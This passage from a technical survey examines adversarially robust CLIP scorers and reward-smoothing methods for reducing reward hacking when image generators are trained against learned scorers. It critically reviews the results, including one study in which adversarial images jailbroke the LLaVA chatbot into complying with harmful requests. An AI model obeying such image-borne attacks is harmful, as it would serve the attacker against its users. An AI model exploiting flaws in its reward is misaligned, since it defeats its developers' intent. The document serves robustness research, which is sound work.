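$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,t)} \ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1.5} \ \Big(1-\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,h(t)\big)\Big).$$

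The text encoder stays frozen, so every caption keeps the embedding it had in ordinary CLIP, which gives the image encoder fixed targets. Freezing the text encoder also saves computation and lets people replace CLIP with CLIPAG in existing programs without changing anything else.

The radius of 1.5, about 1/255 per pixel value, is much smaller than usual in robustness research. Ganz and Elad chose it because they feared that CLIP would lose much of what it had learned. Their dataset was far smaller than CLIP's, and ordinary CLIP does so badly on altered images that correcting it could require large changes to the weights. They also needed only aligned gradients, not a very robust model, and earlier work had found aligned gradients in classifiers trained at small radii. When they tried a limit of 2/255 in the maximum norm instead, the generated images looked much the same, though they slightly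 preferred those from the Euclidean version.

They then compared gradients on photographs and cartoons. Ordinary CLIP's gradients had no recognisable connection to the text and showed the transformer's blocks as a grid. Averaging over noisy copies of the image removed the grid and helped somewhat, but CLIPAG's gradients followed the text best. They judged this by eye, so the results of having a program follow the gradients are better evidence.

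### Drawing with CLIPAG

In the CLIPDraw test described earlier, Ganz and Elad also replaced CLIP with CLIPAG and left all other settings unchanged. Two held-out CLIP models, one with a convolutional encoder (ConvNeXt) and the other with a large transformer (ViT-H/14), matched the drawings to 100 prompts.

| Encoder used for drawing | Distorted copies | Right prompt, ConvNeXt | Right prompt, ViT-H/14 |
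|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without the distorted copies, ordinary CLIP produced nonsense, while the robustly trained CLIPAG produced drawings that another model could often match to their prompts. But the distorted copies helped more than robust training. Ordinary CLIP with the copies scored higher than CLIPAG without them on both scorers, and more than twice as high on ViT-H/14.

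Using both methods worked best, although it is hard to say by how much. The gain over the copies alone was 21 points with one scorer and 2 points, or two drawings out of 100, with the other. CLIPAG also got the higher automatic aesthetic score in 78% of comparisons without copies and 66% with them. However, that score uses CLIP embeddings too, and Ganz and Elad report no human ratings.

The held-out scorers probably didn't favour CLIPAG. Neither had adversarial training, so any quirks they share with the drawing encoder should help ordinary CLIP more. Ganz and Elad make this point about a similar test with VQGAN+CLIP, which steers an image generator by adjusting its internal code. Replacing CLIP with CLIPAG in that test raised the average held-out similarity from 33.4 to 34.3 (cosine similarity times 100).

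### Images without a generator

CLIPAG can generate images by using its gradients to change pixels directly. To choose a starting image, Ganz and Elad fitted a simple statistical model to photographs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. They drew many samples from the model, each resembling blobs of colour, and enlarged the one that best matched the prompt. They then took 1,000 gradient steps, averaging over distorted copies of the image at each step. Starting from plain noise also gave meaningful images.

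The researchers used CLIPAG, which has 150 million weights, to generate 30,000 images from captions in MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 42.3, where lower is better. DALL-E and GLIDE, two text-to-image generators with billions of weights, scored 27.5 and 12.2.

The images matched their captions better than those of CogView, another large generator, with an average similarity of 34.7 against 33.2. But they resembled photographs less closely, and CogView had a much better FID of 27.1. Ganz and Elad say that CLIPAG tends to produce colourful, cartoon-like pictures, perhaps encouraged by words such as "magical" in the prompts. A convolutional encoder gave more saturated colours, and a transformer with smaller blocks left visible artefacts.

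CLIPAG also draws parts of the prompt as text in the picture, as CLIPDraw did with ordinary CLIP. One image contains an attempt at the word "fiesta", and others have "town" and "tower". Robust training at a small radius does little to prevent this because lettering is a large, visible change. A gradient that adds lettering is still aligned with something people recognise, even though they didn't ask for it.

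### CLIP-JEM and the energy loss

Ganz and Elad later concluded that CLIPAG's images were often unrealistic and depended heavily on the distorted copies. CLIP-JEM keeps the adversarial training, at a radius of 3.0, and adds a second loss that lowers the scores of poor images. The name comes from joint energy models, which assign an *energy* to each combination of input and label, with low energy meaning high probability. Here the energy is minus the cosine between image and caption:

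$$p_\theta(I,T)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(I),h(T))\big)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high score is now supposed to mean that an image and a caption are likely to occur together in real data.

To train this, the encoder needs examples of improbable images that it currently scores too high. For each caption, the training program starts from random pixels and follows the encoder's own gradient for 50 steps to raise the similarity. It then trains the encoder to pick out the real image for that caption from a set that also includes the generated ones. Write $I_k$ for the real image that belongs to caption $T_k$, $\tilde I_j$ for the generated images, $c$ for the cosine and $\tau$ for CLIP's scale factor. The loss for one caption is

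$$-\log\frac{e^{\tau c(I_k,T_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau c(I_j,T_k)}+\sum_j e^{\tau c(\tilde I_j,T_k)}}.$$

CLIP's usual loss does not include the second sum in the denominator. This sum is large when generated images score highly, so training lowers their scores relative to the real image's score. This energy loss has a weight of 0.1, and the adversarial loss has a weight of 1.

Earlier joint energy models stored their generated images and improved them over many training steps. That works when there are ten classes, but the same caption rarely comes up twice in a large dataset, so CLIP-JEM generates new images every time.

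The table shows results for MS-COCO captions. An ordinary ViT-B/32 CLIP measured the similarity, and only one of the models used distorted copies when generating.

| Encoder | Architecture | Distorted copies | FID | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | ConvNeXt-Large | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG | ConvNeXt-Large | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-Large | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-XXL | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |
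| CLIP-JEM | ViT-B/32 | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |

The first and third rows give the cleanest comparison because Ganz and Elad trained this CLIPAG with the same settings as CLIP-JEM and left out only the energy loss. Both encoders had adversarial training, but FID was 82.0 without the energy loss and 26.7 with it. Aligned gradients alone therefore did not give realistic images. In a short training run, the energy loss produced nothing meaningful without the adversarial loss.

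Similarity is a poor guide to realism here. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP-JEM has the highest similarity in the table but the second-worst FID, and Ganz and Elad report that its images contain a grid pattern. The held-out model used to measure similarity has the same architecture, so it may share some of the weaknesses that the optimiser exploited.

On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether a generator combines objects and properties correctly, the largest version of CLIP-JEM averaged 0.400, compared with 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2. It was better at giving the right colour, shape or texture to the right object, but worse at spatial relationships such as "on the left of", scoring 0.084 against 0.134. Ganz and Elad attribute this weakness to a known limitation of CLIP. CLIP-JEM's images for a given prompt also look very similar.

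### Pushing scores down and pushing them up

The adversarial part of both methods alters a real photograph to lower its similarity to the correct caption. In one sentence about CLIP-JEM, Ganz and Elad write that the altered images maximise similarity to the matching texts, but their equation maximises $1-\cos$, which lowers the similarity, and their algorithm does the same. The sentence is almost certainly a mistake, because images altered to match their captions better would be easier for the encoder than the originals, and training on them would hardly make it robust.

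Reward hacking goes the other way, with a bad image getting a high score. Adversarial training limits how far the score can fall by shortening the input gradient. For small changes to the image, a shorter gradient also limits how far the score can rise by about the same amount.

This holds only for small changes, and an optimiser that edits pixels freely can make large ones. With pixel values between 0 and 1, uniform noise at CLIP's usual input size is about 112 units from plain grey in Euclidean distance, or 75 times CLIPAG's training radius. The argument also covers only the images and captions used in training. A generator's output may resemble a real captioned photograph at first, but may no longer do so after thousands of updates. Nothing in CLIPAG's loss lowers the score of an image that is already bad.

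CLIP-JEM's algorithm alters photographs to increase the full contrastive loss, which compares each altered photograph with every caption in the batch. One way to increase this loss is to raise the score between a photograph of a dog and a caption about a bicycle, and the encoder learns to resist this. However, the wrong captions come from unrelated images, whereas a generator usually inflates the score for a prompt that its output already roughly fits.

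The energy loss comes much closer to training against reward hacking. It starts with a bad image, follows the gradient to raise the image's score, as a reward optimiser would, and then trains the model to score the result lower. This probably helps explain why CLIP-JEM resisted an attack designed to raise the scores of noise and unedited photographs, although Ganz and Elad don't report the same test for CLIPAG.

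The energy loss covers only one kind of failure. Its bad images all come from direct pixel optimisation, so they don't include the clutter and repeated compositions that fine-tuned generators produce. Training also corrects only the weaknesses that the pixel optimiser finds in the encoder. The encoder is then frozen for use as a reward, so a generator trained against it can keep exploiting any weaknesses that remain.

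### Limiting movement in every direction

Other methods don't single out the correct caption. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, treats CLIP as a classifier for ImageNet. Each class has a caption such as "a photo of a dog", and the encoder trains on images altered to increase the classification loss. The alteration can lower an image's similarity to the right caption or raise its similarity to any of the 999 wrong ones, so TeCoA trains the encoder against both changes for these captions. But a generator's prompts can be about anything, and Schlarmann and colleagues point out that TeCoA can badly distort how images relate to other texts.

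Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses no text at all. It keeps a copy of the original image encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and trains the new one, $\phi$, to give an altered image $z$ the embedding that the original encoder gives the unaltered image $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

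This penalises movement of the embedding in any direction, whether it would raise or lower the score for a given prompt. To see how well this controls the score, write $a=\phi(z)$ and $b=\phi_{\text{org}}(x)$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\left\|\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|}\right\|\le\frac{\|a-b\|}{\|b\|}+\frac{\big|\|b\|-\|a\|\big|}{\|b\|}\le\frac{2\,\|a-b\|}{\|b\|}.$$

A cosine is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so the score for any text can't change by more than the right-hand side. Schlarmann and colleagues prove this bound for the same image passed through both encoders, but the argument works for any two embeddings.

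The bound can be quite loose, because most movements of the embedding change the score for a particular prompt by much less than the maximum. If the original embedding has length 10 and an attack can move the new one 0.5 away from it, the score could change by up to 0.1. That was the whole difference between ordinary CLIP's scores for a good edit and for noise in the test of edited photographs described earlier.

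FARE helps considerably against upward attacks. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, CLIP had to recognise pornographic images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. The attacker changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, twice the training radius, to raise the image's similarity to a set of harmless ones. Ordinary CLIP recognised 4.2% of the attacked images, and CLIP trained with FARE recognised 75.0%. When the attacker tried to make harmless images look pornographic, ordinary CLIP labelled 1.0% of them correctly and the FARE version 50.6%. These attacks raise similarity to images rather than captions, but both kinds rely on the same movement of the embedding.

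Protection can extend well beyond the training radius before it weakens. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA, a chatbot that receives images through a CLIP encoder, with images designed to make it comply with harmful requests. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA complied with 13 of 40 requests when the image was unaltered and 16 when the attack could change pixel values by up to 32/255. At 64/255 it complied with 23, and with ordinary CLIP it complied with 36.

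All these attacks make limited changes to existing images, whereas a generator has no such limit. FARE also trains its encoder to match the original encoder's embedding of every training image. It removes the sudden jumps in the score between similar images, but even a perfect FARE encoder would give high scores to lettering or clutter where ordinary CLIP does.

TeCoA and FARE encoders also appear to have aligned gradients. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models* used both to generate images from text by optimising pixels directly. Ordinary CLIP produced mainly noise, while the robust encoders produced clearly recognisable features of famous people and paintings. Images optimised to match another image's embedding were more realistic and reproduced details as small as written text. The study suggests that text is a harder target because of CLIP's modality gap.

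### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Robust training can also make the score itself more accurate. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tests this on NIGHTS, a dataset of people's judgments about which of two images is more similar to a reference image. The images differ in things like pose, colour, shape and the number of objects. CLIP's choice is the image whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the reference's embedding.

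| CLIP image encoder | Ordinary | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |

The robust encoders did better every time, even though nobody had attacked these images and none of the encoders had trained on human choices. They also did better on a second dataset, which compares small image patches with distorted copies. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training suppresses fragile features and leaves those more closely related to meaning, such as overall shape.

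Most of the advantage on NIGHTS disappeared after the encoders were trained on human choices from the dataset. The ConvNeXt-B versions reached 95.4% with ordinary CLIP, 95.3% with FARE and 95.0% with TeCoA. The ordinary encoder seems to have already had the necessary information, but its plain cosine similarity gave too much weight to other things. Since an embedding-similarity reward uses plain cosine similarity, the results before this extra training are more relevant.

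This would help even methods that ignore the gradient, such as choosing the best of 64 samples. But the experiment compares images with each other, not with text as a reward does. The study leaves image-text alignment for guiding generators to future work.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The results are less favourable for classification from text. Schlarmann and colleagues tested CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and on 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The task in "Cars", one of the 13, is to identify a car's exact model.

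| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of 13 others | Cars | 13 others, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE, radius 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 20.5 |
| FARE, radius 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 32.4 |
| TeCoA, radius 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 50.1 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA, radius 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 37.9 | 31.9 |

In the ImageNet column, TeCoA appears to lose nothing, or even to improve, because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. On the other datasets it lost 13 to 19 points, and FARE lost 6 to 12. Both methods lost more with the larger radius.

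Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. The larger-radius FARE encoder dropped from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, which has broad classes such as ships and horses, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite photographs. A generator rewarded by such an encoder might still learn to draw a car but get a weaker signal about what kind of car to draw.

Robust encoders also made LLaVA worse at detecting whether a particular object was in a picture, an ability that a reward for following the prompt also depends on. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections, was 84.5 with ordinary CLIP, 80.8 with FARE at the smaller radius and 76.3 at the larger one.

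Robust training improves similarity judgements between images but worsens classification, because the two tasks rely on different information. Pose, colour and shape decide most of the choices in NIGHTS, while a classifier may have to distinguish two models of car that differ only in small details, which an attacker could easily disturb. Training at a smaller radius keeps more of these details, which supports Ganz and Elad's decision to use a small radius for CLIPAG. They don't report classification accuracy for CLIPAG or CLIP-JEM, so their papers don't show how much accuracy either model lost.

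### The text encoder

CLIPAG, CLIP-JEM, TeCoA and FARE do not change the text encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) applies FARE's idea to text with a method called LEAF, which trains the text encoder so that its embedding of a caption with a changed character matches the original encoder's embedding of the unchanged caption.

Characters can't change by small amounts, so LEAF finds a harmful change by trial. It first tries inserting a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding most. The change must not create a new English word, since changing one letter can alter the meaning, as from "cat" to "car". Without this rule, the encoder learned to ignore differences that matter. ImageNet accuracy was 74.7% with a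 FARE image encoder and the original text encoder, but fell to 65.5% with LEAF without the rule and 72.6% with it. Accuracy at classifying news articles under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.2%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested an upward attack, in which changes to a search query raise its similarity to an unrelated text. With ordinary CLIP, the right image ranked first for 49.1% of unaltered queries and for 30.7% after the attack changed two characters. With robust image and text encoders, the figures were 48.7% and 40.2%.

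A generator in training can't exploit this weakness because the developer chooses the prompts. A robust text encoder would mainly keep typing errors in a prompt from changing what the reward measures. It could also affect the reward because the image gradient moves the image toward the prompt's embedding, and the reward can't reflect anything missing from that embedding.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to recover captions from their embeddings to see what the embeddings contain. They started with random words and used gradients to adjust them until the embedding matched that of a hidden caption. For three sizes of CLIP, they recovered 34% to 44% of the words with the ordinary text encoder and 46% to 55% with the robust one. Direct optimisation of images also recovers more from a robust encoder.

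The recovered words were mostly in the wrong order, even with the robust encoders. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP treats a caption largely as an unordered collection of words. That would also fit CLIP-JEM's trouble with spatial relationships. If "a cup on a book" and "a book on a cup" have nearly the same embedding, any given image gets nearly the same reward for both captions, however robust the image encoder is.

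## Robust scorers and smoothed rewards in diffusion models

When CLIPAG or CLIP-JEM generates an image by changing pixels directly, nearly everything in the image comes from the encoder's gradient. A diffusion model can already produce realistic images, so a scorer only has to steer it towards the prompt. This leaves less for a robust scorer to improve, and the measured gains from using one for guidance are small.

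Another approach keeps the ordinary scorer and smooths its reward while the generator trains. Some of the reported gains are much larger, but their cause is less clear.

### Guidance with a robust classifier

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced the classifier in Dhariwal and Nichol's method with an adversarially trained one. Guidance needs gradients for images at every noise level, so they couldn't use an existing robust classifier. They trained one from scratch on 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet photographs, using Dhariwal and Nichol's architecture.

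For each photograph, the training program picks a sampling step at random and adds the matching amount of noise. It then searches for a change of Euclidean length at most 0.5 that makes the classifier choose the wrong class, and trains the classifier on the resulting image with the correct label. The search takes at most seven gradient steps and stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, because a stronger attack on top of heavy noise could overwhelm the classifier early in training. Images that the classifier already gets wrong therefore receive no attack, and the attacks grow stronger as it improves.

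This design rests partly on the argument that adding the same function to every logit changes a classifier's gradients but not its predictions. Kawar and colleagues extend the proof to classifiers trained on noisy images. However, guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, where the added function also cancels, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary guidance is unreliable. The gradients they print are better evidence, because at several noise levels the robust classifier's gradients followed the object more closely and had much less noise.

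They then generated 50,000 images with each kind of guidance, using the strength that worked best for each classifier. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | Strength | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
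| Robust classifier | 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Adding an ordinary classifier lowered FID by 2.94, and replacing it with a robust one lowered FID by only another 0.12. The robust classifier's lower recall seems to come from its stronger guidance. When both classifiers had strength 1, the ordinary one had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.53, and the robust one was better on both. At strength 0.5, they were nearly identical. Robust training may matter mainly when the gradient strongly influences the image.

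On CIFAR-10 the gain was negligible. FID was 7.67 without guidance, 7.62 with the best setting of the ordinary classifier and 7.58 with the best setting of the robust one.

FID also relies on the Inception network, which may be unreliable here. Kawar and colleagues argue that robust gradients can't be adversarial to such metrics because people can recognise what these gradients add to an image. But Santurkar and colleagues had found that images made with a robust classifier probably inflated the Inception Score, so human judgements are more convincing.

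In the survey, people saw 200 pairs of images, each pair generated with the same class and starting noise. They chose the image that was more realistic and matched the description better, or said the two were the same. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. Counting the majority for each pair makes the difference look larger, with the robust classifier winning 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary one 31.5%.

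The survey apparently also used strength 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Stronger guidance tends to improve individual images but reduce variety, and people who see one pair at a time can't notice that reduction. Some of the preference may therefore be due to the stronger guidance. Using strength 1 for both classifiers would have tested robust training more fairly.

A robust classifier can also improve images after the generator has finished. *BIGRoC* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) takes gradient steps that make an image more recognisable as its class, while staying within a set distance of the original. The method needs no classifier for noisy images and works with any generator. On ImageNet images from the best diffusion model, it lowered FID by 14.81% to 2.53 at 128 by 128 pixels, and by 7.87% to 3.63 at 256 by 256.

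The first of these reductions implies a starting FID of 2.97, the same as for ordinary classifier guidance in the table. Refining finished images lowered FID more than robust guidance did. People surveyed also preferred the refined images.

### CLIP trained on noisy images

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images, which makes gradients somewhat more interpretable even without adversarial training. *GLIDE* tried the same approach with CLIP, giving the image encoder a noisy image and the number of the sampling step but otherwise training it as usual. Earlier attempts to guide diffusion models with the public CLIP models often needed distorted copies of the image and extra loss terms. The noise-trained CLIP gave better results without them.

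The main comparison was with *classifier-free guidance*, which uses no scorer. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance could. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the scores, so they asked people to compare the images.

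People preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance. Based on Elo ratings, an image made with classifier-free guidance would beat a CLIP-guided one about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for matching the caption. A CLIP-guided image would beat an unguided one about 69% of the time for matching the caption, but only 52% for realism.

A public CLIP model computed the scores, while a different, larger model guided the images. Only half of the guiding model's training data came from the dataset used for the public one. If the suspicion is right, the exploits carried over from a noise-trained CLIP to an ordinary one. The comparison doesn't show whether those exploits were meaningless texture or recognisable exaggeration. In either case, training on noise didn't make CLIP's score a reliable target.

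### Guidance with CLIP-JEM

Ganz and Elad used CLIP-JEM to guide diffusion models that had learned to generate ImageNet pictures without any text. At each of 25 sampling steps, the generator estimates the finished image $\hat x_0$, and the encoder's gradient shifts this estimate towards the prompt $T$:

$$\hat x_0 \leftarrow \hat x_0 + w\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}\cos\big(f_\theta(\hat x_0),\,h(T)\big).$$

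The sampler, called DDIM, then mixes the estimate with the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ to get the next, slightly cleaner image:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon .$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ rises from nearly 0 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end. If the predicted noise stays the same, the change that the encoder's gradient makes to the estimated image is multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ in the next image. The effect is therefore weak at first and strongest at the end, when no denoising steps remain to remove a meaningless pattern. The gradient also stops at the estimated image and doesn't pass back through the generator, which might have filtered it. This kind of guidance should therefore benefit more than most from an encoder with aligned gradients.

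The evidence for CLIP-JEM guidance in diffusion models is a set of printed examples showing images generated from the same starting noise with and without guidance. The guided images match their prompts, but Ganz and Elad report no FID or human ratings for them and don't show what ordinary CLIP would have produced with the same formula. They do compare the two encoders in CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP without distorted copies. CLIP-JEM produced meaningful results there and ordinary CLIP did not, but this comparison is also by eye and involves no diffusion model.

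### Measuring reward sharpness

Instead of retraining the scorer, Kwanyoung Kim and Byeongsu Sim change how the generator learns from it. Their method in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, called RSA-FT, works with reward backpropagation. It rests on the idea that a reward is least trustworthy where a small change to the image could lower it a lot. They define *reward sharpness* as the average size of this drop over the generated images $x$:

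$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\Big].$$

Finding the true minimum for every image would be slow, but a first-order approximation is enough for a small radius $\rho$. Let $g=\nabla_x r(x)$. Then $r(x+\delta)\approx r(x)+g\cdot\delta$, and the dot product is lowest when $\delta$ points directly against $g$ and is as long as the radius allows. This gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right),\qquad S\approx\rho\;\mathbb{E}_x\|g\| .$$

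For a small radius, sharpness is thus roughly the radius times the average length of the input gradient. It measures how steep the reward is, regardless of the slope's direction, so a reward that rose steeply as a blob turned into a dog would count as sharp even though its gradient was perceptually aligned.

Kim and Sim measured the sharpness of the reward while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT, backpropagating through one sampling step. They also scored the images with PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.802 and with ImageReward at −0.669, so images tended to get lower held-out scores when the reward around them was sharper.

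This doesn't show that sharpness causes reward hacking. The measurements come from a single training run, and two quantities that both drift during training will usually be correlated. The number of updates so far might well predict the held-out scores just as closely. Unusual images could also explain the correlation if HPSv2 is steeper around them and the other scorers rate them lower. Training a generator on a less sharp reward is a more direct test.

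### Training on a flattened reward

RSA-FT replaces the reward with its lowest value nearby:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta).$$

An image then gets a high reward only if its close neighbours do too. The training program generates an image, computes the reward's gradient, and moves the image a distance $\rho$ in the opposite direction. It then computes the gradient again at this slightly worse image and backpropagates that gradient to the generator.

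A Taylor expansion shows what this does. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the reward, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Then

$$\nabla r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\approx g-\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}=\nabla\big(r(x)-\rho\|g\|\big).$$

So the generator approximately maximises the reward minus a penalty for steepness. The correction depends entirely on $H$. If the reward is close to linear within the radius, $H$ is nearly zero and the gradient barely changes, even if its direction is meaningless. Flattening can therefore steer a generator away from places where the reward gets steeper, but giving an ordinary encoder aligned gradients requires changing its Jacobian, which adversarial training does.

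RSA-FT also perturbs the generator's weights $\theta$. It moves them a distance $\rho_w$ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest:

$$\epsilon_\theta=-\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\|\nabla_\theta r\|}.$$

The training program computes the gradient with these altered weights but applies the update to the original ones. Kim and Sim adapted this from sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still perform well after small changes.

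The two perturbations are closely related. Since $\nabla_\theta r=J_G^\top g$, where $J_G$ records how each pixel responds to each weight, altering the weights moves the image by approximately

$$J_G\,\epsilon_\theta=-\rho_w\,\frac{J_GJ_G^\top g}{\|J_G^\top g\|}.$$

This contains the same matrix $J_GJ_G^\top$ that filters the gradient in ordinary reward backpropagation. The image perturbation can be any pattern of pixels, including ones the generator could hardly produce. The weight perturbation includes only changes the generator can make, which are also the ones it could exploit. RSA-FT uses both, so each update requires a second pass through the generator.

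### Results with RSA-FT

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to DRaFT-LV, AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune, four ways of training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. DRTune sends gradients through about a tenth of the sampling steps, spaced evenly, and then jumps to a predicted finished image as ReFL does. The table shows average scores on the HPD prompts, a test set published with HPSv2, before and after adding RSA-FT. HPSv2.1 is the version of the training reward used for testing.

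| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

The last two ImageReward results come from the supplement, which gives 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune. The main text gives 0.903 for DRTune, which appears to be an error. The supplement also lists slightly higher starting scores for AlignProp, 25.12 on HPSv2.1 and 20.35 on PickScore.

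With RSA-FT, AlignProp improved far more than the others, by 7.09 on HPSv2.1, 1.32 on PickScore and 0.496 on ImageReward. But without RSA-FT it had hardly raised the training reward, and with RSA-FT it still scored lower than plain ReFL. The large gain may therefore reflect how poorly AlignProp worked with these settings more than any reduction in reward hacking.

For the other three methods, HPSv2.1 rose by between 0.64 and 1.41. DRTune's PickScore rose by only 0.01.

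Another surprise is that RSA-FT raised the training reward itself in every comparison. If it worked only by blocking exploits, one might expect lower training rewards and higher held-out scores. The perturbations probably also make training more stable, or help the generator find images that all the scorers rate highly. Either effect would be useful, but separate from resistance to reward hacking.

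Kim and Sim tested only ReFL and DRTune on newer generators. With these methods, the gains in HPSv2.1 were larger on Stable Diffusion XL (0.86 to 1.54) than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but smaller on Stable Diffusion 3 (0.21 to 0.55) and Flux, another large model (0.16 to 0.26). The paper prints gains of up to 1.54 for Stable Diffusion 3, but these are identical to the XL gains and don't match the scores beside them. Ordinary reward training also had little effect on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, raising HPSv2.1 by less than one point.

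On Stable Diffusion 3, reward training slightly lowered the held-out PickScore on the HPD prompts, from 22.40 to 22.37 with ReFL and to 22.33 with DRTune. Adding RSA-FT raised both to 22.41, almost the same as before any reward training.

### Which perturbation helps, and how large it is

The supplement tests the two perturbations separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With three of the four training methods, perturbing only the weights gave a higher HPSv2.1 score than perturbing only the image. This is consistent with the idea that the most important changes are the ones the generator can make, although most of the differences were small.

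Kim and Sim write that each perturbation consistently helps on every score, but in their DRTune results, either perturbation alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, and perturbing the weights alone also slightly lowered HPSv2.1. In a separate test of radii on Stable Diffusion 3, perturbing the weights alone apparently worked better than perturbing both the weights and the image, scoring 32.01 versus 31.86 on HPSv2.1 and 22.48 versus 22.41 on PickScore.

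The best radius for the image perturbation is hard to explain. Kim and Sim tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01. If this is a Euclidean length and pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly over a 512 by 512 image changes each value by about 0.003 on a 0 to 255 scale. CLIPAG's training radius is 150 times as large. The reward's gradient should hardly change over such a short distance, yet this perturbation alone raised AlignProp's HPSv2.1 from 25.12 to 30.98.

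The code may scale the perturbation differently from the formula. AlignProp's training may also have been so unstable that a tiny perturbation changed its trajectory. Repeating the runs with other random seeds, and with random perturbations of the same length, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Kim and Sim also measured how far training moved the images from those of the original generator. With ReFL, RSA-FT lowered the FID between the two sets from 76.36 to 48.70, so some of its benefit there could come from changing the generator less. With DRTune, it raised the FID slightly, from 88.82 to 92.92, which suggests that RSA-FT doesn't always work this way.

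### Related scorers and a small human study

PickScore is a weak check on a generator trained with HPSv2 because both scorers started from the same CLIP model. ImageReward is more independent. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), it builds on BLIP, a different image-text model, and was trained on about 137,000 expert rankings. ImageReward also had the weaker correlation with sharpness. But because it was also trained on human preferences, it may reward some of the same exaggerations.

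*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found signs of such shared biases in inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of an image. The study used different scorers to choose preferred images and trained a separate model on each scorer's choices. The model trained on HPSv2's choices beat most of the others when public reward models evaluated the results. When GPT-4 evaluated them instead, it was well behind the model trained on PickScore's choices in one of the two set-ups.

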